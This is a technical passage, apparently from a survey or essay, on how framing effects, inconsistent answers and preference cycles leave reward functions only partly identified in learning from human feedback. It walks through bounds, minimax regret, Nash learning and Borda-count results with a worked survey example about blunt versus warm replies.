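Nobody knows the true share in the pension data. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) tested Goldin and Reck's point estimate on an experiment that included a neutral frame. In that experiment, Serra-Garcia and Szech asked about 600 people whether they would get a COVID-19 vaccination. Some saw a page with "appointment" preselected, some saw a page with "no appointment" preselected, and some saw the neutral frame, in which they had to choose without a default.

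| | Share who would stay unvaccinated |
|---|---|
| No appointment by default | 34.2% |
| Appointment by default | 30.3% |
| No default | 33.5% |
| Goldin and Reck's estimate, without using observed traits | 31.5% |
| Average of the two defaults | 32.3% |
| Estimate from response times | 33.8% |

If we take the no-default answers as true, the true figure lies within the interval that monotonicity implies. But the point estimate is less accurate than a plain average, which suggests that consistent and inconsistent people differed.

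Benkert and colleagues offer another way to get a point estimate, using response times. People tend to answer faster when their preference is strong. In the candour survey, the company would find the moment when the share of the comparison-first group who have chosen B and the share of the candour-first group who have chosen A add up to 100%. If that happens after six seconds, at 48% and 52%, the estimate is that 52% prefer A. The idea is that an indifferent person takes as long to choose B when the order favours B as to choose A when the order favours A. Anyone with a real preference chooses their preferred option faster than that when the order favours it.

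The result for vaccination is encouraging but weakly supported. With roughly 200 people per group, the sampling error is larger than the whole gap between the two defaults. When Benkert and colleagues redrew their samples 5,000 times, the response-time estimate was the closest of the three in 56.7% of cases. Their method also requires the two frames to push the indifferent person equally hard in opposite directions. This is reasonable for two mirror-image defaults, but for question order it is the same symmetry assumption that was hard to defend earlier.

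### What this means for collecting preference labels

A company that wants to use these bounds has to randomise the order of its questions and store that order with every label. The usual record for reward learning has two replies and a weight, but not the order. If the company kept only the pooled figure of 52.5% from two equal groups, A could have won 100% in one order and 5% in the other. Even with monotonicity, the share who prefer A could then be anywhere from 5% to 100%. With the order recorded, the same data narrow that range to between 40% and 65%.

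Labelling sessions usually have more than one frame at once. The *Online Appendix* covers cases where, for example, an option's position and the default both matter, provided each pushes everyone's choices in one direction regardless of the other. The analyst then compares the two extreme conditions. In the candour survey, one would put the candour question first and A in the favoured position, and the other would put the comparison first and B in the favoured position. If A won 68% in the first condition and 36% in the second, the interval would run from 36% to 68%. Goldin and Reck also extend the method to graded answers, such as a scale from 1 to 7, by splitting the scale in two at each point and treating each split as a choice between two options.

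If the company has already collected its labels without randomizing question order, it may still be able to compare how different teams' answers changed over time. Suppose one team of raters switched question order in March and another never did. The second team's answers show how much the first team's would have changed without the switch, assuming both teams' answers would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

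Asking each person in both orders may not avoid these problems. Goldin and Reck, citing work by LeBoeuf and Shafir from 2003, caution that the sequence in which people see the frames may itself affect what they choose. Suppose respondents compare the replies, answer the candour question, and then compare the replies again. At first, 40% choose A. Another 25% choose B but would have chosen A if they had seen the candour question first. When asked again, 15% of respondents switch to A, while the other 10% remember choosing B and stick with it. The company therefore sees 40% choose A twice and 45% choose B twice, and concludes that 47.1% of consistent people prefer A, compared with 53.3% in the random groups. It could detect the problem with a separate group that sees the comparison only after the candour question, because 65% of that group would choose A, compared with 55% of the repeat answers.

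Language models that judge replies can avoid this, because an engineer can run the model afresh in each order. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that changing the order of the replies moved one reward model's score on an instruction-following benchmark between 75.8 and 29.6. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an evaluator that had learned to favour the first reply. On average, order contributed 1.5 times as much to its score as content did. Shuffling the replies balanced out the order effect across examples but left it in each score, whereas scoring every pair in both orders and taking half the difference removed it.

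### What a single comparison leaves open

Other bounds in work on human feedback arise because we don't know how strongly people feel. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys results for the case in which each person makes one comparison. Even if no frame affects anyone, we generally can't tell from the percentage of people choosing each reply which one has the higher average reward.

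For example, suppose everyone's reward for A exceeds their reward for B by 0.104. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 52.6% of answers favour A. Suppose instead that 70% of people prefer A by 1 and 30% prefer B by 3. Again, 52.6% of answers favour A, but the average reward is 0.2 higher for B. The company could not tell which population it has from single comparisons between these two replies, however many it collected.

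Halpern and colleagues describe a way to measure how far a learner's policy could fall short of the best possible one. For every set of individual reward functions compatible with the answers, they divide the average reward of the best policy by that of the learner's policy. The largest such ratio is the policy's distortion. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the rationality parameter β is large, no method can guarantee a distortion much below β/2. The guarantee is worse when respondents are more careful, because their answers reveal less about how much more they value one option than the other.

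Under some conditions on how rewards relate to the features of replies, asking each person for two comparisons is enough to recover how different kinds of preferences are distributed in the population. But these results assume that the first comparison doesn't affect how the person answers the second. A company worried about question order would have to randomise which comparison comes first and check whether people answer a given comparison differently when it comes second.

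## Learning a set of reward functions and acting on it

Knowing that between 40% and 65% of people prefer the blunt reply is not enough to decide which reply the company should send. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem on a larger scale, because many reward functions fit what a person does. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most methods pick one of these functions arbitrarily and then act as if it were the true one. A learner can instead keep the whole set and look for an action that does reasonably well whichever function in the set is true.

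### Reward functions that fit a person's behaviour

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, study this set, which they call the feasible reward set. Let J^π(r) be the total reward that the respondent's behaviour π earns on average under the reward function r, and let J*(r) be the most that any behaviour could earn. If the respondent behaves optimally, the feasible set contains every r for which

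J*(r) − J^π(r) = 0

If the analyst assumes only that the respondent's shortfall lies somewhere from L to U, the condition becomes

L ≤ J*(r) − J^π(r) ≤ U

The respondent described earlier picks the blunt reply A after the candour question and the warmer reply B otherwise. If each question order comes up half the time and does not affect which reply is better, the respondent loses |g| in one order and nothing in the other, where g is the reward gap r(A) − r(B). The average shortfall is therefore |g|/2.

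| Assumed shortfall | Feasible values of g |
|---|---|
| Exactly 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| 0 to 0.3 | −0.6 to 0.6 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | −0.2 to −0.1, or 0.1 to 0.2 |

Assuming optimality leads to the precise conclusion that the replies are equally good, but few people would believe the assumption. Raising U makes the assumption more credible and the conclusion less precise, which is the tradeoff Manski describes for survey data. Raising L above zero rules out a tie but still allows either reply to be better, because we can know that someone makes mistakes without knowing which answer is the mistake.

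The range also needs a scale, because a shortfall of 0.1 means little without a limit on how large rewards can be. Measuring a person's shortfall requires already knowing their reward function, so L and U are assumptions about the respondent. Treating question order as a frame is another such assumption. Without it, a reward function that assigns more reward to A in one order and to B in the other would fit this behaviour with no shortfall.

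Other kinds of feedback have feasible sets too. If a respondent says that A is at least as good as B, the set contains every reward function with r(A) ≥ r(B). If the respondent gives a percentage instead, the Bradley–Terry model allows only one value of r(A) − r(B). Lazzati and Metelli combine several pieces of feedback by keeping the reward functions that belong to every set, though conflicting answers may leave none.

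### How much data the set requires

When there are few possible situations, known algorithms can estimate the feasible set accurately. If they can sample the respondent's choice in any situation and the results of any action, the number of samples they need grows no faster than the square of the number of situations. This is impractical for a car or a helicopter, which can face an enormous number of situations. Ordinary reinforcement learning can handle such cases if rewards and the effects of actions depend on a few known features. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the same structure is not enough for learning the feasible set.

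Their proof can be restated with the two replies. An optimal respondent chooses between a blunt and a warm reply for each of S business plans. The reward depends only on tone, with 0 for warmth and some number θ between −1 and 1 for bluntness. If the respondent always picks the blunt reply, θ could be anything from 0 to 1. If they pick the warm reply for one plan and the blunt reply for the rest, θ must be 0, because both tones have to be optimal. A learner that has not seen the choice for every plan cannot tell which of these sets is correct, so it needs at least S observations.

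The same minimum applies when the respondent may fall short by up to U, but the proof then depends on a much smaller difference. With 100 plans and U equal to 0.1, θ lies between −0.1 and 1 for a respondent who always picks the blunt reply, and between about −0.101 and 1 for one who makes a single exception. A wider range is therefore useful in practice as well as more credible, because one odd answer no longer reduces the set to a single point.

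A feasible set usually contains infinitely many reward functions, so no program can list them all. Lazzati and colleagues test one proposed reward function at a time. They score it by the shortfall J*(r) − J^π(r) or, if the respondent's shortfall is assumed to lie in some range, by how far it falls outside that range. A lower score means a better fit. In their example, someone eats a muffin when cake and soup are also available. A reward function that gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0 scores 0.01, while one that gives the cake 1 and the other two 0 scores 1. Neither is in the feasible set for an optimal respondent, but the first clearly explains the choice better.

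Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, first explores the environment to find out where actions lead, without using a reward function. To test a reward function, it estimates the highest total reward achievable under that function from this exploration, and the respondent's total from their recorded behaviour. It accepts the function if the difference is at most some threshold. In the environments with a few known features, the number of samples the algorithm needs does not depend on the number of situations.

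Estimation error creates some uncertainty near the threshold. If the estimated scores are accurate to within ε, an analyst who wants every function with a true score of at most Δ can set the threshold at Δ + ε. The algorithm will then also accept some functions with true scores up to Δ + 2ε.

A reward function with a good score can still lead to bad advice. If the first reward function in the example had given the soup 1 and the cake 0, it would have recommended soup instead of cake. Its score would still have been 0.01, because watching someone eat a muffin does not show whether they prefer soup or cake.

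### When the ambiguity does no harm

It may not matter which reward function in the set is true. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise by sorting reward functions into groups. Let f(R) be the data that a respondent with reward function R would produce if the learner could observe them without limit. Two reward functions belong to the same group if they produce the same data, and these groups form what Skalse and Abate call the invariance partition of f. Now let h(R) be whatever someone wants to compute from the reward function, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless for that purpose if

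f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies h(R₁) = h(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions.

Respondents who follow the Boltzmann model meet this condition when the learner uses the reward in the same environment it learned from. Skalse and Abate prove that all the reward functions in a group then rank policies in the same order. For example, adding ten to the reward of both A and B does not change which one the assistant should send.

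The result is weaker for an optimal respondent. As long as the respondent sometimes chooses each of the options tied for best, their behaviour identifies the best policies, but usually not the order of the rest. For example, if someone always picks A from three replies, the company can't tell from those choices which of the other two to use if A becomes unavailable.

Moving to a new environment can make the ambiguity harmful even under the Boltzmann model. Suppose half of the users who get a blunt reply revise their plan and half give up. One reward function gives 1 for either outcome, while another gives 2 for revising and 0 for giving up. A blunt reply is worth 1 on average under both, so a respondent who judges replies by their average results would give the same answers with either function. Suppose also a warm reply is worth 0.5 under both. The company then launches the assistant in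 a market where every user who gets a blunt reply gives up. The blunt reply is still worth 1 under the first function but 0 under the second, so the warm reply is now better under the second. More answers from the original market would not show which function is right.

Skalse and Abate prove that the problem can arise after any change in how actions lead to outcomes, however small. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The larger the distance, the worse optimising one function could do by the standard of the other. In the new environment, every group contains pairs of functions whose distance is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1.

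Extreme rewards partly explain why a small change can have such a large effect. If revising is worth 1,000 and giving up is worth −998, a blunt reply is worth 1 when half of users give up, but about −19 when 51% do. If rewards were limited to between 0 and 1, the same change could shift the reply's value by at most 0.01. The theorem is a good reason not to assume that a learned reward will transfer, but it does not show that transfer typically goes badly.

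Lazzati and Metelli object that this way of sorting uses is all or nothing. Suppose only two reward functions are left. Under the first, reply A is worth 1 and reply B is worth 0. Under the second, A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 1. The best reply differs between them, so the ambiguity counts as harmful, yet a company that always sent A would lose at most 0.1. Lazzati and Metelli suggest sending each reply half the time would be better still, but that would lose 0.5 on average under the first function. Sending B about one time in eleven would reduce the largest expected loss, but only from 0.1 to 0.091.

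### From a range of shares to a range of rewards

To measure possible losses in the candour survey, the company has to convert its bounds on the share of people who prefer A into bounds on the reward gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is the log-odds of that share, so the set contains every gap from −0.405 (for a 40% share) to 0.619 (for 65%).

Goldin and Reck's bounds did not need this logistic assumption because they concern how many people prefer A, whereas a reward gap also implies how much better A is. The range does not account for the possibility that a minority prefers B strongly enough to give it the higher average reward.

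### Choosing a reply

Under the minimax regret rule, the company works out the most each reply could lose compared with the better one, and sends the reply for which this loss is smallest.

| Reply sent | Regret if the gap is −0.405 | Regret if the gap is 0.619 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.405 | 0 | 0.405 |
| B | 0 | 0.619 | 0.619 |

The company should send A. With two replies, this rule always favours the one whose possible advantage is larger.

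The choice does not depend on the logistic assumption, although the size of the regret does. Suppose the company counts the users who get the reply they prefer. If 40% prefer A, sending A pleases 20 percentage points fewer users than sending B. If 65% prefer A, sending B pleases 30 points fewer than sending A. The worst-case regret is therefore smaller for A on this measure too.

If the company can randomise, it can do better than always sending A. Sending A to about 60% of users and B to the rest makes the expected regret 0.245 at both ends of the range. This limits the average regret across users, but an individual user may still get the wrong reply.

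Maximin is a simpler rule, under which the company picks the reply whose lowest possible reward is higher. The choice depends on where the company sets zero. If B's reward is zero, A's could be as low as −0.405, so maximin favours B. If A's reward is zero, B's could be as low as −0.619, so maximin favours A. Both versions describe the same gaps and predict the same answers. Regret avoids this problem because it is a difference between two rewards, so adding a constant to both leaves it unchanged.

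However, regret depends on the unit of reward. If the company doubled the rewards in only the functions that favour B, the range would run from −0.81 to 0.619 and minimax regret would favour B. In the survey, the logistic model prevents this by using the same β for every function in the set. With rankings alone, the analyst would have to add a rule to prevent it, such as limiting all rewards to between 0 and 1, because doubling all of a function's rewards leaves its ranking unchanged.

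Someone willing to assign a probability to each gap can average over the set instead. If every gap from −0.405 to 0.619 is equally likely, the average is 0.107 and A wins. If only the two ends are possible, B wins when the probability of −0.405 is above about 60%. This approach suits a company with good reasons to trust one question order more than the other. But the probabilities can't be estimated from the survey, because every gap in the range fits the answers equally well. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume no distribution over the set.

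### Estimating a preference from an uncertain reward

Lazzati and Metelli describe a reward learning problem by two ingredients, the feedback and what someone wants to do with the reward. Writing 𝓡 for the set of reward functions that fit the feedback, and ℓ(r, x) for the loss from choosing x when r is true, they look for the x that achieves

min over x of [ max over r in 𝓡 of ℓ(r, x) ]

When x is a policy and the loss is how far x falls short of the best policy, this formula gives minimax regret. It also covers other uses, such as estimating how much someone prefers one policy to another. Its value is the lowest worst-case loss the learner can achieve, which Lazzati and Metelli call the uninformativeness of the feedback for that use.

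The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates a preference between two policies. It finds the smallest difference m and the largest difference M between them that any feasible reward function gives, and uses the midpoint, (M + m)/2, as its estimate. The error is at most half the range, (M − m)/2.

Applied to the survey, this gives 0.107 as the safest guess for the true gap, though it could be off by as much as 0.512. Under the assumption that the two question orders push equally hard in opposite directions, the same numbers were the true gap itself and the strength of the push.

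To find m and M, Rob-ReL starts with a guess at the reward function and attaches a penalty to each piece of feedback that conflicts with the guess. It then alternates between adjusting the rewards and adjusting the penalties, raising each penalty for as long as the conflict remains. The feedback can include demonstrations with a known limit on how far they fall short of optimal behavior, comparisons of two trajectories (recorded sequences of situations and actions), and comparisons of two policies.

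With high probability, the estimate's error exceeds the unavoidable worst case by at most ε, and the estimate of that worst case is also accurate to within ε. The required data and computing steps grow only polynomially with the number of situations and actions, the length of the task and 1/ε. However, the guarantee requires at least one reward function to satisfy every piece of feedback with some room to spare. If someone says once that A is at least as good as B, and later that B is at least as good as A, only reward functions that rate the two equally fit both answers, and these have no room to spare. The condition also excludes demonstrations that the analyst assumes to be perfectly optimal, so the guarantee covers inconsistent demonstrations only if the analyst allows for enough error.

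The experiment is a small simulation in which an agent drives for five steps along a three-lane road with balls, squares and triangles on it. A simulated person called Alice values these at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and Lazzati and Metelli generated six pieces of feedback consistent with those values. The task was to estimate how much more Alice would value always steering right than always steering left. The true difference was 0.39. Rob-ReL calculated that the difference could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02 given the feedback, so it returned the midpoint, 0.2, which could be off by at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward function consistent with the feedback could have given an error as large as 1.64.

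This example illustrates the method well but is a weak test of it, because Alice never contradicted herself and the algorithm received the exact policies and effects of actions instead of estimating them. Even under these conditions, the range included zero, so the feedback did not establish which policy Alice preferred.

When the task is to output a reward function, the safest choice may lie outside the feasible set. In the last row of the table on the inconsistent respondent, the gap is either between −0.2 and −0.1 or between 0.1 and 0.2. The guess with the smallest worst-case error is zero, which the assumed shortfall rules out. Zero is a reasonable hedge, but a company that reported it as the respondent's preference would be making a claim it knew to be false.

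### Asking another question

*Regret-Based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) is an early use of minimax regret for learning rewards. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model of decisions made in steps, where each action affects the next situation. Because people have difficulty stating exact rewards, Regan and Boutilier computed the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over all the rewards that were still possible, and used that regret to decide what to ask next. The minimax regret rule goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951.

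They used bound queries, which ask whether a reward is above or below some value. In the candour survey, such a question could be whether A's advantage over B is at least 0.3. A yes would show that A is better. A no would leave a range from −0.405 to 0.3, in which choosing B could cause a regret of up to 0.3. If the company only needs to know which reply is better, it doesn't need an accurate estimate of the advantage. Asking whether the advantage is at least zero would then be much better, because either answer would identify the better reply and remove all the regret.

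In their experiments, Regan and Boutilier found near-optimal policies without determining the entire reward function. But bound queries assume that people can answer them correctly. People in the survey answered differently in the two orders when asked whether A is at least as good as B, so asking again might only add another conflicting answer.

A different kind of information can help more. When the company gave respondents extra time, the range for the share who prefer A narrowed to 45% to 50%, which corresponds to a gap from −0.201 to 0. Choosing B then carries no possible regret, while choosing A could carry a regret of up to 0.201, so the company should switch from A to B. The narrower range lies inside the original one, which shows that minimax regret can favour a reply that later turns out to be worse, even when all the assumptions hold.

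Finding the policy with the smallest worst-case regret can also be hard. Regan and Boutilier's *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* speeds up the calculation by using only policies that are optimal for at least one reward function in the set. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, they explain that there are usually too many such policies for this to help much, so they add and remove them as answers come in, which makes the result approximate.

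### Large sets and cautious choices

A critic might say that a believable set will often be too large to guide anyone. If the company no longer assumes that the candour question pushes everyone the same way, the share who prefer A could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. Sending A could then please anywhere from 90 percentage points fewer users than sending B to 100 points more. Minimax regret still favours A, but that recommendation is of little use. If the planner is unrestricted, every reward function is feasible, and the company can do no better than toss a coin.

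A decision rarely depends on everything that remains unknown. Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, note that good policies can often be found without a complete reward function. In the survey, the company could rule out a third reply that was worse than A under every feasible reward function, however wide the range between A and B. A large worst-case loss is also useful, because the company then knows not to rely on the result. In that case, Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback or, if that is impossible, accepting a weaker guarantee than a worst-case one.

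Another response is to measure loss relative to the person's own performance instead of the best possible performance. Lazzati and Metelli point out that some imitation methods already do this while guarding against the worst reward function. A perfect copy of the person then loses nothing under any reward function, however large the set is. This suits a company that trusts its respondents' behaviour, but it helps little with order effects, because a perfect copy would also change its answers when the question order changed.

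The objection that minimax regret is too cautious is harder to dismiss, because the rule ignores how plausible each reward function is. If the lower end of the range moved from −0.405 to −0.7, the company would switch from A to B, even if nobody thought a gap of −0.7 at all likely. The rule is less pessimistic than maximin, since it also counts the loss from missing a good option, but the most extreme functions in the set still determine the choice. An analyst who finds those functions implausible should narrow the set and state the assumption that justifies doing so. Lazzati and Metelli also mention 2020 work by Brown, Niekum and Petrik that puts a probability distribution on rewards and applies risk measures to it. Such measures can give bad outcomes extra weight without making the choice depend only on the worst one.

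Minimax regret can itself produce inconsistent choices. Suppose the company adds a third reply, C, which offers only praise, and two reward functions are possible.

| Reply | Reward if people want candour | Reward if people want warmth | Worst regret without C | Worst regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.619 | 0 | 0.405 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.405 | 0.619 | 0.619 |
| C | −1 | 1 | – | 1.619 |

The company sends A when C is unavailable but B when C is available, even though C has the largest worst-case regret and the rewards of A and B have not changed. A respondent who did this would violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the Boltzmann model assumes. Averaging over a prior never causes a switch from A to B, because adding C cannot change the average reward of either.

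## When no reward function fits the answers

Minimax regret needs at least one reward function that fits the answers, and for some sets of answers none exists. If a respondent strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the rewards would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

Percentages can conflict in the same way. Suppose the company compares the blunt reply A, the warmer reply B and the praise-only reply C in pairs, with equal numbers of answers for each pair. A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70%, and C beats A 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's reward would have to exceed B's by 1.386, B's would have to exceed C's by 0.847, and C's would have to exceed A's by 0.405. As in the earlier 70% cycle, these gaps must add up to zero for any reward function, but they add up to 2.639.

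### Cycles within one person and between people

Pooled answers can form a cycle even when no one's own preferences do. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three people that also applies to the three replies. One person ranks them C > A > B, another B > C > A, and the third A > B > C. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

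One person's repeated choices can form a cycle on average, even if the person never holds a cyclic preference. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* tests a model of this, in which a person always has a complete ranking, but not always the same one.

A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three claims "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in any mixture of rankings, the percentages of answers supporting each claim add up to at most 200%. The company's percentages add up to 210%, so they can't come from a mixture of rankings if the same mixture produces the answers to every pair. Adding Boltzmann errors doesn't help, because the same limit applies to the Boltzmann model.

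Below 200%, the company has to ask the same people about all three pairs to find the cycle's source. The source matters because a disagreement between people is something someone has to settle, whereas a cycle in one person's answers raises doubts about whether that person has a ranking to learn. Cycles within one person may be uncommon. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* describes violations of transitivity as relatively scarce in earlier data, but warns that they can occur when one test mixes different motivations.

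### Repairing the answers

Economists measure how inconsistent a shopper's purchases are, and two of their measures also suggest how to repair the inconsistency. Engle-Warnick and Mishagina (2016), in *Insensitivity to Prices in a Dictator Game*, give an example with four purchases of two goods at changing prices. The table labels the baskets W, X, Y and Z and shows what each would have cost on each occasion.

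| Basket bought | Cost of W | Cost of X | Cost of Y | Cost of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 12.0 | 9.2 | 8.0 | 16.4 |
| X | 7.5 | 10.0 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| Y | 8.0 | 11.8 | 10.0 | 9.4 |
| Z | 10.0 | 17.3 | 14.6 | 11.1 |

Buying a basket suggests that the shopper prefers it to anything cheaper on that occasion. The shopper bought W when X was cheaper, but bought X when W was cheaper. The shopper's choices between W and Y conflict in the same way.

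Houtman and Maks proposed in 1985 to keep the largest consistent set of choices. Here, discarding the purchase of W is enough, and the other three purchases then rank the baskets X, Y, Z, W. This method assumes errors are rare but allows errors of any size.

Afriat's efficiency index, from around 1970, keeps every purchase but counts a basket as affordable only if it cost less than some fraction of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest fraction that removes the conflicts, here 9.2/12, or about 0.77. At that fraction, X no longer counts as affordable when the shopper bought W, nor does W when the shopper bought Y. The remaining comparisons rank X above W and W above Y, so the two repairs disagree about whether W is better than Y. Afriat's repair assumes that any choice may waste some money, but no more than about 23% of what the shopper spent.

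The same thing happens with the three replies. With 100 answers per pair, the ranking A, B, C agrees with 190 of the 300 answers, more than any other ranking, so discarding the fewest answers puts B above C. Replies have no budget to shrink, but an analyst could let all three reward gaps miss their targets by the same amount. The smallest possible miss is 0.880, and the resulting rewards rank the replies A, C, B.

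Several repairs can also fit the answers equally well. If a respondent compares each pair of three replies once and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, discarding any one answer restores consistency. Each reply ranks first in one of the three possible repairs, and choosing a repair would require knowing which answer was the mistake.

Answers that no reward function fits may not be mistakes. Engle-Warnick and Mishagina asked people to divide money between themselves and someone else at 41 different prices. Most people's violations of consistency tended to disappear when the analysis treated the prices as less extreme than they were. These people may have chosen consistently but responded to something other than the recorded prices.

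### Learning pairwise preferences without a reward

Munos and colleagues drop the reward function. Their preference model takes two replies at once and estimates P(A ≻ B), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers A to B. It can store 80%, 70% and 60% as they are. The assistant still needs a rule for choosing, so Munos and colleagues look for the policy that does best against its strongest rival:

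π* = arg max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) ]

In this game, two players each pick a policy and try to produce the reply that people prefer. Both playing π* is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can do better by switching. π* guards against the worst-case rival policy, while minimax regret guards against the worst-case reward function.

Let a, b and c be the probabilities that the policy sends A, B and C. A beats B by 60 percentage points, B beats C by 40, and C beats A by 20. To break even against a rival that always sends A, the policy's gains from sending C must match its losses from sending B, so 20c = 60b. Breaking even against a rival that always sends B requires 60a = 40c. The probabilities are therefore 1/3 for A, 1/6 for B and 1/2 for C.

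| Policy | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Always B | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Always C | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| A 1/3, B 1/6, C 1/2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Each individual reply loses to another reply, but nothing beats the lottery. Bradley–Terry gives A a reward of 0.405 and both B and C a reward of 0. It predicts that A beats C 60% of the time, but C beats A 60% of the time.

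The Bradley–Terry result also depends on how often the company compares each pair. If it compares A with C more than two and a half times as often as each of the other pairs, the best fit puts C first, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Munos and colleagues prove that this sensitivity arises whenever Bradley–Terry cannot fit the preferences exactly. A pairwise preference model avoids this sensitivity if it is flexible enough and has unlimited data.

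They also argue that the equilibrium reflects divided opinion better than a reward model does. In one of their examples, three groups of almost equal size have preferences that form a cycle. A reward model recommends a single reply, and a tiny change in the groups' sizes makes it switch to another. The equilibrium gives each reply a probability of about a third, and these probabilities change only slightly when the group sizes do.

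Voting theorists had already studied this rule under the name "maximal lotteries". Halpern and colleagues point out that if one reply beats every other, the lottery always picks it. They also report an advantage that doesn't depend on cycles. When everyone has ordinary rewards and answers by the Boltzmann model, the maximal lottery achieves the best possible worst-case distortion, about β/2 for large β, while standard reward learning can do no better than about β.

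For language models, Munos and colleagues keep the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, which here guarantees a single equilibrium. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeatedly improves the model against a blend of its current and starting versions. In a summarisation test, another language model preferred the best Nash-MD version to a standard RLHF model 59.8% of the time. They caution that the comparison was not designed to show which approach is better.

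Later work derives a policy from pairwise preferences in different ways. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) turns the preferences into a weighted network of replies and runs a Markov chain on it. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) studies a version of the game that accounts for risk.

A lottery is easier to defend for a divided population than for an individual. One user in six gets B, even though 80% of answers favour A over B. If a cycle comes from mistakes, the lottery preserves those mistakes.

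### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains what standard reward learning does with answers that no single reward function generated. It defines hidden context as anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who answered, the day of the week, or a lapse of judgement. Question order is also hidden context if no one recorded it.

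Let u(a, z) be the utility of reply a in context z. The data reveal only an average over contexts:

p(a, b) = probability that u(a, z) > u(b, z), with ties counting as half

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the company samples all pairs equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks replies by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another reply. Training raises a reply's reward when it wins more often than the model predicts and lowers the reward when it wins less often. At the best fit, each reply's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Because the predicted rate rises with the reward, replies that win more often get higher rewards. In the company's data, A wins 60% on average and B and C each win 45%, which is why B and C tie.

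Now suppose everyone ranks the replies A, B, C after the candour question and B, C, A when the comparison comes first. The company opens 60% of sessions with the candour question, whichever pair it is comparing, and doesn't record the question order.

| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
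| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats both B and C head-to-head, but Bradley–Terry ranks B first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that a Borda count can miss an option that wins every head-to-head comparison. A would come first if C were left out of the data, but with C included, A comes first only if more than two-thirds of sessions open with the candour question. Including C can therefore change which reply the company sends, even though nobody ranks C first in either question order.

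Pairwise learning would choose A here, and C would not affect that choice. But it would choose B if fewer than half of the sessions opened with the candour question, so the choice still depends on the company's scheduling.

A Borda count can be an acceptable compromise. Halpern and colleagues explain that it favours replies that many people find acceptable over replies that divide opinion, although critics say this rewards blandness. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility when hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every reply.

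*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) keeps a single reward function but changes how the learner fits it. The method looks for the reward function that contradicts the fewest answers. If people's rewards vary symmetrically around the average, the majority in each pair prefers the reply with the higher average reward, and the method recovers the correct ranking. In a simulation of real users, it reduced disagreement with the population's preferences from 12% to 8%. But symmetry makes majority cycles impossible, so the assumption is false for the cycle of 80%, 70% and 60% majorities. The method would rank those replies A, B, C, as discarding the fewest answers does.

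Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of utilities for each reply instead of a single number. They tested this on a dataset in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the replies explained 89% of the variation in utility when the training data covered only helpfulness, 77% when it covered only harmlessness, and 53% when it covered both. The company could take a similar drop as a sign that something it had not recorded was affecting the answers. The drop would not show that question order was responsible, or which order to trust.

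### Which cycles a reward model can detect

Reward models usually convert a reply into a list of numerical features, called an embedding, and compute the reward from those features. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that the embedding affects which conflicts in people's answers reach the model. If two replies have the same features, they must get the same reward, and a cycle of preferences that includes them may disappear from the data.

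Dong and colleagues compare a reward model's prediction error with that of a model that knows the true percentages. They split the excess error into embedding loss, which comes from treating different replies as the same, and agreement cost, which comes from forcing the remaining percentages into a single reward. The table applies this to the company's cycle, averaging over the three pairs.

| What the features distinguish | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
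|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.098 | 0 | 0.098 |
| A from the other two | 0.085 | 0 | 0.085 |
| All three replies | 0 | 0.085 | 0.085 |

Distinguishing B from C doesn't reduce the error here, because the best-fitting reward function gives them the same number. It only moves the error from one column to the other.

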